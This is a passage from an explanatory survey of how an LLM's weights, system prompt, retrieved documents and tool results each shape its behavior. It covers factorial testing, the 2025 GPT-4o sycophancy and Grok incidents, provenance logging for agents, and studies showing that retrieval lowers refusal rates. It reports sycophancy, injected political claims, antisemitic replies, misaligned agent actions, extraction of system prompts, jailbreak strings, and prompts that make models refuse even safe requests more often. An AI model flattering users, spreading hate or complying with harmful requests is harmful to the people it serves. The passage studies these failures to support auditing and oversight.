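A head that reacts to a missing sentence doesn't necessarily affect the answer, so Li and colleagues also intervened. Switching off the ten highest-scoring heads changed the output by 2.23 on their scale, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads, but the random results varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.76) that this is weak evidence. A test on Qwen2-7B is more convincing. The researchers turned down the five highest-scoring heads and MLPs whenever they were pushing the model away from its answer. The share of responses that contradicted a correct passage fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Doing the same to random parts cut the share only to 12.7% and made the answers noticeably less accurate.

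Such a list may not always hold. Fouilhé and colleagues cite research that found that heads that favor the context can start to favor memory, and vice versa, when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

### How training shapes the choice

Whether a model relies more on its weights or its context depends partly on its training data. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people, so they could change one property of the data at a time.

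When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from the context. When documents repeated each person's details in different words, it learned both, because it had to recall a detail at the first mention but could copy it at the second. It then followed the context whenever the context conflicted with its memory, even for facts it had memorized very well.

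Next, the researchers made 1% of the details in the earlier paragraphs wrong. This made copying slightly unreliable, and as the model's memory improved, it came to rely on memory over the context. But it also got worse at using the context to answer questions about people it had not been trained on, and by the end of training it answered only 31.5% of those questions correctly. Making some people very common in the data and most people rare raised this to 84.0%, because the model still needed the context for the rare people and so kept the ability to use it.

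When the training data combined repetition, a few errors and uneven frequency, the model tended to rely on its memory for people who appeared often in the data and on the context for people who appeared rarely. Sometimes it followed a passage that contradicted a rare person's details even though it could recall those details correctly.

Those results come from experiments on a very small model. Kim and colleagues studied two larger open models, comparing each before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The table shows which value the models gave when a passage contradicted what they had learned.

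| Model | Memory, before | Context, before | Memory, after | Context, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 87% | 5% | 18% | 78% |
| OLMo-7B | 55% | 39% | 21% | 72% |

The result may also depend on how long the tuning lasts. *Context-Parametric Inversion* reports that reliance on the context rises early in instruction tuning and then gradually falls. Two versions of the same model can therefore rely on different sources, and a probe trained on one may not work on the other. Brink and colleagues say that each model needs its own probe, and that updating a model often requires generating new examples too. They estimate that adding another model takes a few dollars in fees and about ten hours on one graphics processor.

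## Testing the system prompt separately from the model and the documents

The system prompt is part of the context, so in principle we could score it like any other passage, but it is harder to score than a document because it can affect answers in several ways. The museum's prompt supplies the key to the exhibition codes, which is useless without the catalogue entry. It might also tell the assistant to be cheerful, which would slightly change every answer, or to answer only from the museum's documents. The last instruction contains no facts about the Eiffel Tower, but it could stop the assistant from using the date in its weights. Much of a system prompt's effect therefore appears only in combination with the documents or the weights.

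*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors and found far more instructions on how to operate than on values or what to refuse. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) describe how a model's developer and the company deploying it can each add instructions to the system prompt that the other doesn't see, while users typically see neither set.

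### The factorial swap

Suppose the museum tells its assistant to match the tone of its sources. In the same week, it adds old visitor comments, some of them rude, to the corpus. The assistant starts insulting visitors, and the staff want to know which change caused this.

In a *factorial* experiment, they would test every combination of old and new versions on the same questions and count the insults. These are invented results:

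| | Old documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 1% | 2% |
| New prompt | 3% | 20% |

Changing only the prompt adds 2 points, and changing only the documents adds 1. If the effects simply added up, making both changes would give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4%. The actual rate is 20%, and the difference is the *interaction*:

interaction = 20 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 16 points

The *main effect* of a change is its average effect over all settings of the other factors. The new prompt adds 2 points with the old documents and 18 with the new ones, so its main effect is 10 points. The new documents add 1 point with the old prompt and 17 with the new one, so their main effect is 9 points. With two factors, main effects are the same as Shapley values, which add up to the total increase of 19 points.

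But the main effects would also be 10 and 9 if the four rates were 1%, 11%, 10% and 20% and there were no interaction. Withdrawing the visitor comments would then leave the assistant insulting 11% of visitors, instead of 3%. The interaction distinguishes these cases. It is positive when two sources work only together, and negative when either is enough alone, because adding the second then has no effect.

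Testing one change at a time can mislead whether the test starts from the old system or the new one. Someone who adds each change alone to the old system will see 3% and 2%, and may approve both. Someone who reverses each change alone in the new system will see drops of 18 and 17 points, and may blame whichever change they reversed first.

If the museum has also replaced its model, there are eight combinations to test. Suppose the rates above belong to the new model, and the old model gives 1%, 3%, 2% and 4%. The prompt and documents then don't interact in the old model, so the 16 points depend on all three changes, which is called a *three-way interaction*. The main effect of the new model is only 4 points, because it makes no difference in three of the four settings.

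Rare behavior takes many runs to measure. With n independent runs per combination, the standard error of the interaction is √(Σ p(1 − p)/n), where the sum runs over the four rates. With 200 runs per combination, the standard error is about 3.3 points, which is small enough to establish an interaction of 16 points. The same runs would produce about two insults with neither change and six with the new prompt alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

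The staff also have to decide what "the same documents" means. If the assistant writes its own searches, it may retrieve different passages under a new prompt or model. The staff can supply a fixed set of passages to isolate how the prompt changes the assistant's reading of them, or let the assistant search to see the prompt's whole effect, including on what the assistant finds.

### How much system prompts change behavior

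Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters where a model is told who its user is. They gave six commercial models a user's identity, such as "a Christian", either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models then described each of 50 demographic groups, and a classifier scored how negative the descriptions were. For each group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score across user identities from the highest, then averaged these ranges. The table shows how much larger the average range was when the identity was in the system prompt.

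| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user's message gave that identity instead, the model described centrists neutrally as people who draw ideas from both left and right.

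However, the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. Some or all of the difference may therefore come from that instruction rather than from the identity's position. A factorial version would test the identity in both positions, with and without the instruction.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used a factorial design. They combined 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, and kept the requests the same across prompts. One kind of prompt told the model to prioritize refusing unsafe requests, another to answer directly, and another to ask for clarification.

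A prompt can raise refusals in two ways: by helping the model recognize unsafe requests or by making it refuse more of everything. To separate these, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F is the share of safe ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. For example, a model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If a new prompt raises these rates to 93% and 31%, c falls to about −0.5, but d′ is still about 2. The model has become stricter without becoming more discerning.

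That is mostly what happened. The next table gives partial η², which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| Factor | Telling unsafe from safe (d′) | Readiness to refuse (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the prompts to answer directly. Refusal prompts raised the share of refusals to 20.8%, from 15.5% under the other prompts. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily, with no reliable change in d′.

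The model's large share partly reflects the choice of models, which ranged from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The three commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt in this analysis, while the others answered 850. The analysis estimated only main effects, so a prompt that helped one model and hurt another would count as unexplained variation. The researchers did not vary the retrieved documents, and they leave open whether the pattern would hold if the documents varied too.

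Other experiments suggest that the same change of prompt can affect models differently. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a plain prompt with one labeled "info". On one measure of persuasion, the "info" prompt lowered GPT's effect from 0.204 to 0.110 but raised Claude's from 0.174 to 0.203 and Grok's from 0.104 to 0.137. An average over the models would hide these opposite changes. However, the 95% confidence intervals for the two prompts overlap for every model, so more data is needed to confirm that the changes go in opposite directions.

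How much a system prompt affects the output also depends on the task. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) measured how much of the variation in similarity between outputs depended on whether they came from the same prompt, a copy of it or an unrelated one. The average was 24.4%, but it was 42.9% for mathematics word problems, which a model can work through in many styles, and 1.7% for a multiple-choice exam.

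Some changes to the system prompt have little effect. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, replaced a ChatGPT-style system prompt with ones in the style of Claude and Gemini and found no systematic difference on 50 samples. GPT-5.2's failure rate for sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement, was 0.58 under all three prompts. Two other models stayed at 1.00, the maximum, so no prompt could have raised their rates. All three prompts were general-purpose, so the result doesn't show what a prompt aimed at sycophancy would do.

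### What outsiders can detect

People outside a company can often tell that its system has changed. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) ask a chatbot the same questions many times on two occasions, convert the answers into embeddings, and compare the average embedding from each occasion. To judge whether the difference is more than chance, they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two batches and count how often the averages end up at least as far apart as before. In a test with Grok 4's real system prompt, the method flagged all 37 pairs of batches in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't.

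They assume that the model stays the same, so an alarm could equally mean that the weights changed. Telling the two apart requires running the old weights with the new prompt, or the new weights with the old prompt, and providers rarely allow this. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion changed between a version tested in February 2026 and one tested in July, but could not establish why. The earlier version is no longer available, so its weights can't be run with either prompt.

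The same obstacle affects three public incidents from 2025, which the companies traced to different sources.

### GPT-4o and flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to the weights. The company had combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

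OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. A factorial test would have missed the problem too, because it can reveal interactions only in the behaviors it measures.

The account describes the process in detail but gives no rates of sycophancy for any version. The repair doesn't show what caused the sycophancy either. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier weights on Monday. It said the prompt change reduced much of the harm, and that stored memories about users had made the behavior worse in some cases. So the prompt and the context both affected a problem that OpenAI attributed to training.

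Fortune (2025) reported a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who said he had extracted the system prompt during the incident and again after the rollback. He identified differences between the two versions that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt in between to reduce the flattery, so any difference could be part of the fix rather than the original cause. To test this, an outsider would have needed to run the withdrawn weights with both prompts, and ChatGPT no longer offered those weights. OpenAI's own explanation is plausible, and the company had the access needed to check it, but nobody outside could.

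### Grok and South Africa

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. The company said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process.

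The statement did not include the altered instruction or any test results. Better evidence came from outside. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's reply was about white genocide. She also noted that its answers to different people made nearly identical points, although chatbot answers usually vary. Since Grok raised the same subject even when asked about something unrelated, the user's message is unlikely to have been the cause.

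It doesn't show that the system prompt was the source, however. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suggested that a second model with access to search had received the instruction and then passed a "Post Analysis" into Grok's context. If so, he pointed out, according to Futurism, somebody who asked Grok for its system prompt wouldn't find the instruction there. In both explanations somebody at xAI added an instruction, but the text reached Grok by different routes. Only xAI's records of what entered the context could show which was right.

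The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on. This would help outsiders check later changes, as long as the published text matched the prompt in use.

### Grok and extremist posts

Two months later, the published prompt apparently didn't match the one Grok was running. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. People first suspected a line in the published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had just told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

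xAI itself gave a different explanation, blaming a code update that was "independent of the underlying language model", Ha (2025) reported in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*. The update had added outdated instructions, and xAI singled out three passages, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

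This explanation closely resembles the case of the museum's rude visitor comments, because the instructions and the posts do much more harm together than either does alone. If it is right, rerunning the hateful threads without the three passages should remove most of the extremist replies, and so should keeping the passages but replacing the threads with harmless ones. xAI said that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that it removed instructions to see what changed. It published no rates, so we can't calculate an interaction.

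Outsiders couldn't easily run the test. Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. After xAI disclosed the wording, outsiders could have tried it on another model, but that would not have shown how Grok 3 behaved.

The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanation "easily falsified". KnowTechie's *Grok and xAI apologize for “horrific behavior”* reported his objection that Grok had started some of the hateful exchanges without provocation. If he was right, the instructions or the weights could sometimes produce the behavior without extremist posts in the thread. Individual examples can't show how often this happened. They count against the claim that Grok only echoed its users, but not against a large interaction. In the museum example, the interaction is large even though the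 assistant insults 3% of visitors without the rude comments.

A week later, when asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found a viral meme about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". Although the error came from retrieved text, xAI fixed it by adding a line to the system prompt that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, as Willison documented. When a behavior depends on a combination of sources, changing any one of them may stop it, so a successful fix to the prompt doesn't show that the prompt was at fault.

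## Recording sources through a tool-using agent's run

An *agent* is a system in which a language model works in several steps, calling tools and reading the results before it decides what to do next. Suppose the museum turns its assistant into an agent. A teacher asks it to book a visit on Friday for 30 pupils, in the room with the Orrin clock, and the run has four steps:

1. The agent searches the museum's documents for the clock. The search returns a guide page, which puts the clock in the East Gallery, and a page about the café.
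2. It asks the calendar tool when the East Gallery is free on Friday. The calendar returns 11:00.
3. It asks the booking tool to reserve the East Gallery at 11:00 for 30 people. The tool returns a confirmation.
4. It tells the teacher that the visit is at 11:00 in the East Gallery.

The mistake in the reply comes from the guide page, which is out of date; the clock is now in the West Gallery. But by step 4 the words "East Gallery" also appear in the agent's own requests and in the confirmation. An agent creates this kind of overdetermination when it copies a source into text that it later reads. If we delete the guide page just before step 4, the agent will probably still write "East Gallery", so leave-one-out would score the page near 0. Correcting the page at that point might not change the reply either. To see the page's effect, we have to correct it before step 1 and repeat the whole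 run.

### The PROV model

One remedy is to record where each text came from as the run proceeds. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the consortium that develops web standards, defines a general vocabulary for such records. It has three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a car.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
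- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. It can be a person, an organization or running software.

In the museum's run, the entities are the system prompt, the teacher's request, the retrieved pages, the tool requests, their results and the reply. Each tool call is an activity, and so is each time the model writes something. The model and the museum are agents in PROV's sense, and the model acts on the museum's behalf.

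We can draw the record as a graph whose arrows point back toward origins. One arrow leads from the reply to the model's writing in step 4, which generated it. From there, arrows lead to everything in the model's context, including the confirmation. The confirmation leads back to the booking call, then to the booking request, then to the model's writing in step 3, and eventually to the guide page. But equally valid paths lead to the café page, which had nothing to do with the booking.

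PROV has a separate relation for real influence, called *derivation*. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but we wouldn't normally say that the picture derives from it. Derivation requires a chain of uses and outputs, but the chain alone is not sufficient, and PROV does not specify how to establish that there was real influence. Its basic arrows also don't distinguish alternative sources from sources that work only together, which a provenance polynomial represents with sums and products respectively.

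### Use and dependence

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, adapts PROV to language-model agents. For each tool call, it proposes recording the tool, its schema (the description of the inputs it accepts), the value of each argument, the result, and whatever later used that result. The arguments need particular care because a single call can mix sources. In the museum's booking request, the number 30 comes from the teacher, the room from the guide page and the time from the calendar.

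The survey defines nine relations between the parts of a run. Five of them are enough to describe the problem here.

| Relation | Example from the museum's run | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The model had the café page in its context in step 3 | Read the log |
| Depend-on | A different guide page would have led to a booking for a different room | Rerun with the page changed |
| Trigger | Without the teacher's request, there would have been no search | Rerun, unless software started the step automatically |
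| Derive | The request repeats "East Gallery" from the guide page | Compare the texts, or ask the agent |
| Support | The guide page is a reason to believe that the clock is there | Judge the texts |

Software can log the first relation directly. The others usually need an experiment or a judgment, however detailed the logs are. Wang and colleagues write that "a step may consume ten artifacts and depend on one". They recommend spending the budget on a record of each step, replayable runs, and careful annotation rather than on logs of every token.

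Testing each possible dependence takes at least one replay, so the number of replays grows quickly. In the museum's run, the model had 2 texts in its context when it wrote the search query, 5 for the calendar request, 7 for the booking request and 9 for the reply. That makes 23 possible dependences in four steps, and each would need several replays if the model's answers vary from one replay to the next.

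Derivation is also less certain than the table suggests. Under the survey's rules, a claim that came from the weights has no derivation link to a document that was merely in the context. This rule is sensible, but when the document contains the same claim, comparing the texts can't show whether the claim came from the document or the weights.

### Passing labels along

A cheaper approach is to give every source a label and pass the labels along with the text. The most cautious rule gives each output all the labels of its inputs:

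L(output) = L(input₁) ∪ L(input₂) ∪ …

The next table applies this rule to everything the model wrote in the museum's run.

| Text | Labels under this rule | Where its content came from |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | System prompt, teacher | Teacher |
| Calendar request | The same, plus guide page and café page | Teacher, guide page |
| Booking request | The same, plus calendar | Teacher, guide page, calendar |
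| Reply | The same, plus booking tool | Guide page, calendar, booking tool |

By step 4, the reply has all six labels. If the agent saves a note about the visit, any later run that reads the note starts with all six. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and points out that labels serve no purpose once every piece of data has all of them. It also says that nobody yet has a better general assumption for text that a model wrote from several inputs.

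An advantage of the rule is that it can't miss a source in the context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes it as sound but possibly too conservative, and mentions an alternative from Siddiqui and colleagues. Their method looks for the messages that influenced a response, then has the model regenerate the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful and needs fewer labels. Regenerating it matters because the model can't copy anything from a message it no longer has.

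If we drop the labels without rewriting the text, we may lose a real source. The guide page appears to have no influence in step 4, because the confirmation also names the East Gallery. Dropping the page's label there is harmless as long as the confirmation still carries that label. But if the same test had wrongly dropped the label in step 2, the page would be missing from the record of every later step.

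*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes *explicit* propagation, in which part of a source reappears in the output, perhaps in altered form, from *implicit* propagation, in which the source affects a decision without its content appearing. For example, if a page says that large groups need a safety form, the agent may open the forms tool without repeating a word of the page, so a search for shared text would miss the page's influence. Each label in the paper's scheme has a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly suggests measuring how much information an output carries about each source.

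Another way to limit the labels is to decide in advance where they stop. *AgentLoupe* (2026) follows them through the operating system, for example from a program to a file it writes, then to the next program that opens that file. Each independent prompt to the model starts a new chain instead of continuing the old one. This keeps the record manageable, but it loses a source whenever earlier work shaped a supposedly independent prompt.

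### Asking the agent to name its sources

In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) train a model to record its sources as it writes. The model answers questions about images using seven tools, including web search, a calculator and a text reader. With each sentence of its answer, it names a tool call, the relevant part of the result, and how the sentence relates to that part: quotation, compression (a faithful summary) or inference.

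A verifier checks that the call took place, that the evidence is authentic and that the stated relation holds. During reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, the reward is

R = A × T × (w₀ + w₁ × cited calls / all calls)

where A is 1 for a correct answer and T is 1 if every source record passes every check. Otherwise they are 0, so a single bad record cancels the reward for a correct answer. The last part penalizes calls that the answer never cites, and w₀ and w₁ are constants.

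The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 2,550 questions. Traceability accuracy relies on a language model as judge. Provenance F1 combines the share of the model's source records that are right with the share of the reference records that it found.

| Training | Correct answers | Traceability accuracy | Provenance F1 | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
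| Tool use only | 70.9% | – | – | 4,949 |
| Tool use and source records | 73.6% | 77.5% | 70.7% | 4,034 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 93.6% | 90.5% | 3,486 |
| Without the reward for citing calls | 75.1% | 87.3% | 79.3% | 4,251 |
| Without the reward for valid records | 74.6% | 91.7% | 82.8% | 3,839 |

These are good scores, but the reference records are reconstructions. A model wrote them afterward, using the correct answer and logs that didn't show which result supported which statement. The researchers tested each record by removing each piece of cited evidence, and discarded the record if nothing changed. This makes the remaining records more credible, but it also removes cases in which two tool results gave the same fact, which are the hard ones for attribution.

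Every sentence must cite at least one tool call or the whole record fails, so the model has no way to mark a sentence as remembered. A model that answers from its weights can therefore earn the reward only by finding a tool result that agrees with its answer, which is post-rationalization as Wallat and colleagues define it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks establish support but don't prove that the model used the evidence internally.

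In one of their examples, a model is asked when a manufacturer shown in a picture entered motorcycle racing. The model used one tool to describe the picture and another to read the text in it, then searched the web. Its answer cites the description for the manufacturer and the search for the year, so the researchers call the text reader redundant. But the text reader ran before the search, and its result may have affected what the model searched for. A later version of the model answered correctly without the text reader, so the step was probably unnecessary, but that doesn't show that the first version ignored the result.

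### Actions with no path back

In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) ask whether an action could have come from any recorded source, rather than which source it came from. If it couldn't, they treat this as a sign that the agent has departed from what the user wanted. They focus on honest mistakes, such as paying Daniel $30 when the user asked to request $30 from him.

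Their system, ProvenanceGuard, examines each proposed action that would change something, in three stages:

1. Is the tool relevant to the task?
2. Can each argument be derived from the user's request or an earlier tool result?
3. Does the context leave only one reasonable action?

The second stage allows the agent to work out some values by reasoning. If a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, it would accept a payment of $1,700 because the amount follows from the request. It would reject a museum booking for 35 people because nothing in the run gives that number. The system exempts arguments that the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an email.

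The researchers compared this with asking a model whether the action was misaligned, and with a single prompt that explained the provenance rules. The table shows averages over 11 models. A *trace* is the record of one run.

| Measure | Simple question | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned traces missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned traces missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
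| Aligned traces interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful traces interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The impressive 2.1% is mostly a result about unclear requests. The researchers chose those Agent-SafetyBench cases because the agent lacked necessary information, which is what the third stage looks for. That stage checks whether another action would be equally justified, not where the proposed action came from. WorkBench has a broader mix of errors, so it is probably the better guide to how well tracing works. The system missed nearly one in five misaligned traces there.

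The figures for false alarms are less certain. Only 34 traces in the first set were aligned, too few to rule out a real increase in interruptions. Neither set recorded the agent's plan, which the method needs, so GPT-5 reconstructed the plans from the traces.

ProvenanceGuard also uses a language model to decide whether a path exists, so a path means the value *could* have come from the context. If the agent remembered the East Gallery from its training and the guide page also mentioned it, the booking would pass. The booking could fail if the agent correctly filled in the school's postal code from memory. This is a reasonable rule for what an agent may do, since a user may not want it to act on facts that nobody supplied. But it can detect content from the weights only when the context doesn't also contain it, which limits its use for attribution.

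### What a log leaves out

A complete log shows what the model received before it acted, but not whether the model used it. Recording more of the run can even make a wrong explanation look more plausible. Once the log contains a page that names the East Gallery, that page seems the obvious source for the booking, and readers have little reason to ask whether the name came from the weights.

Suppose instead that the agent books the North Gallery, which no text in the log mentions. The name may have come from the model's training data, such as an old version of the museum's website, or the model may have made it up. Or the name may have been in text that reached the model but not the log. For example, the tested version of ProvenanceGuard covers the user's request, the tools' documentation and earlier tool results, but not the system prompt, so a room specified there would appear to have no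 source.

A replay can help distinguish these cases. If the model receives exactly the logged context and names the North Gallery again, the name can be explained without a missing log entry. If it never names the gallery in many attempts, something is probably missing from the log, or the provider has changed the model. The museum would need to have saved the original tool results and document versions, because Friday's calendar may have changed by Thursday.

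There is no agreed measure of how complete such logs are. Wang and colleagues explain that the missing part is hard to count because nobody recorded it. They suggest building test systems that record everything and comparing ordinary logs with those. Even with a complete log, people can disagree about the correct graph, for example about whether the output depends on a page that was present but unnecessary. One proposal is to accept only the smallest graph that explains the output, but the survey notes that this discards genuine overdetermination, where more than one source was enough to produce the output.

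Outsiders also have to trust whoever keeps the log. In the Grok incident of May 2025, for example, only xAI had the records. None of the agent systems in the survey is documented as protecting its records against later changes, such as with a digital signature. A signature could show that nobody edited the records afterward, but not that they included everything the model received.

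## What retrieval does to a model's safety results

An agent's log can list the documents a model read, but it can't show how they affected its answers. Researchers can measure the effect on safety across many answers by keeping the weights fixed, changing what the model reads, and counting the harmful answers.

Suppose the museum tests its model with thousands of requests it should refuse, and the model refuses nearly all of them. The staff then connect it to their documents, which contain nothing dangerous. The experiments below suggest that the test result may no longer hold, even though neither the weights nor the documents seem to pose a risk.

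### Safe documents and unsafe answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question once without documents and once with the five English Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labeled the answers safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with the documents. Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those answers covered all 16 risk categories instead of 7.

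The documents were mostly harmless. A set of five paragraphs counted as unsafe if two judge models agreed that at least one contained a harmful answer, and 94.7% of the sets were safe. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
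| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers is 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 9.2%. An unsafe set was four times as likely as a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer, but 94.7% of sets were safe, so safe sets preceded 82% of the unsafe answers.

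Gemma was probably bad at using documents, which made it look like an exception and seem safe. It also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents. They report that the model occasionally put harmless information to a harmful use and frequently added information from its weights, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. They give no counts for either pattern.

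The prompts with and without documents also had different instructions, so the experiment changed two things at once. Telling the models that they could also use their own knowledge made almost no difference to the rates, but that result doesn't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of being asked to answer from them.

Testing a model without documents can also make it look less safe than it is with them. The researchers used software to find strings of text that made Llama 3 8B comply with requests it had refused, and most of these strings stopped working once documents were in the context.

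### Agents with and without search

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered both alone and as an agent that could choose whether to search Wikipedia or the web. For comparison, the paper included versions of the open models whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals, though the editing worked much better on some models than on others. The table shows refusal rates on SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents.

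| Model | Alone | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Edited weights, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | – |

The margins of error are roughly 6 to 12 points, so GPT-4o-mini's drop with Wikipedia could be due to chance, but the open models' drops are too large for that. The agents also scored worse at avoiding stereotypes. On one set of questions, Gemma's score fell from 4.83 to 2.22 out of 5 with Wikipedia. Adding safety instructions to the agents' prompts recovered some of the lost refusals, but not reliably.

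Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than the edited models do alone. The claim holds for several models on the questions about bias. But on both sets of harmful requests, every agent in the main experiment refused more often than the edited version of its model. A supplementary test fits the claim better. With a search method that matches text by meaning, Llama refused 36% of the SafeArena tasks, while its edited version refused 54%.

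They then varied the search, using Llama. A single retrieved document produced most of the change in behavior, and up to four searches, each returning ten documents, added little. Better search queries didn't make the agent less safe, though they raised the share of relevant documents found in a separate test from 17% to 50%. They concluded that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its amount or accuracy.

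Their design can't fully support this, because they never deliberately gave an agent irrelevant text. The agents also had tools and instructions to search, which the models alone did not. The drop could therefore come from the topic of the documents or from the instructions, and the researchers suggest that instructions to retrieve and answer may weaken the safety instructions.

The decision to search may matter too. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the models they were built on, and up to three times as often after further training for correct answers. Harmful answers were more common when an agent had searched, especially when its queries were unsafe. This is only a correlation, since a model willing to search in response to a harmful request may have been willing to answer it anyway.

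### Four sets of documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the search step and chose the documents themselves. They tested five open models on 346 harmful questions, each in four conditions:

- no documents
- one Wikipedia article that contains the harmful answer, at least in part
- articles on the same topic that don't contain the answer
- random articles on harmless topics

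The study also included harmless questions to check that the models could use documents at all. The table shows how often each model gave the content of the reference answer. For the harmful questions, a lower figure means safer behavior.

| Model | Harmful, random | Harmful, on topic | Harmful, answer present | Harmful, no documents | Harmless, answer present | Harmless, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
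| Gemma 3 12B | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% | 25.7% | 90.1% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% | 6.4% | 87.8% | 4.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% | 26.0% | 84.4% | 4.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% | 10.4% | 91.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% | 15.9% | 82.4% | 3.6% |

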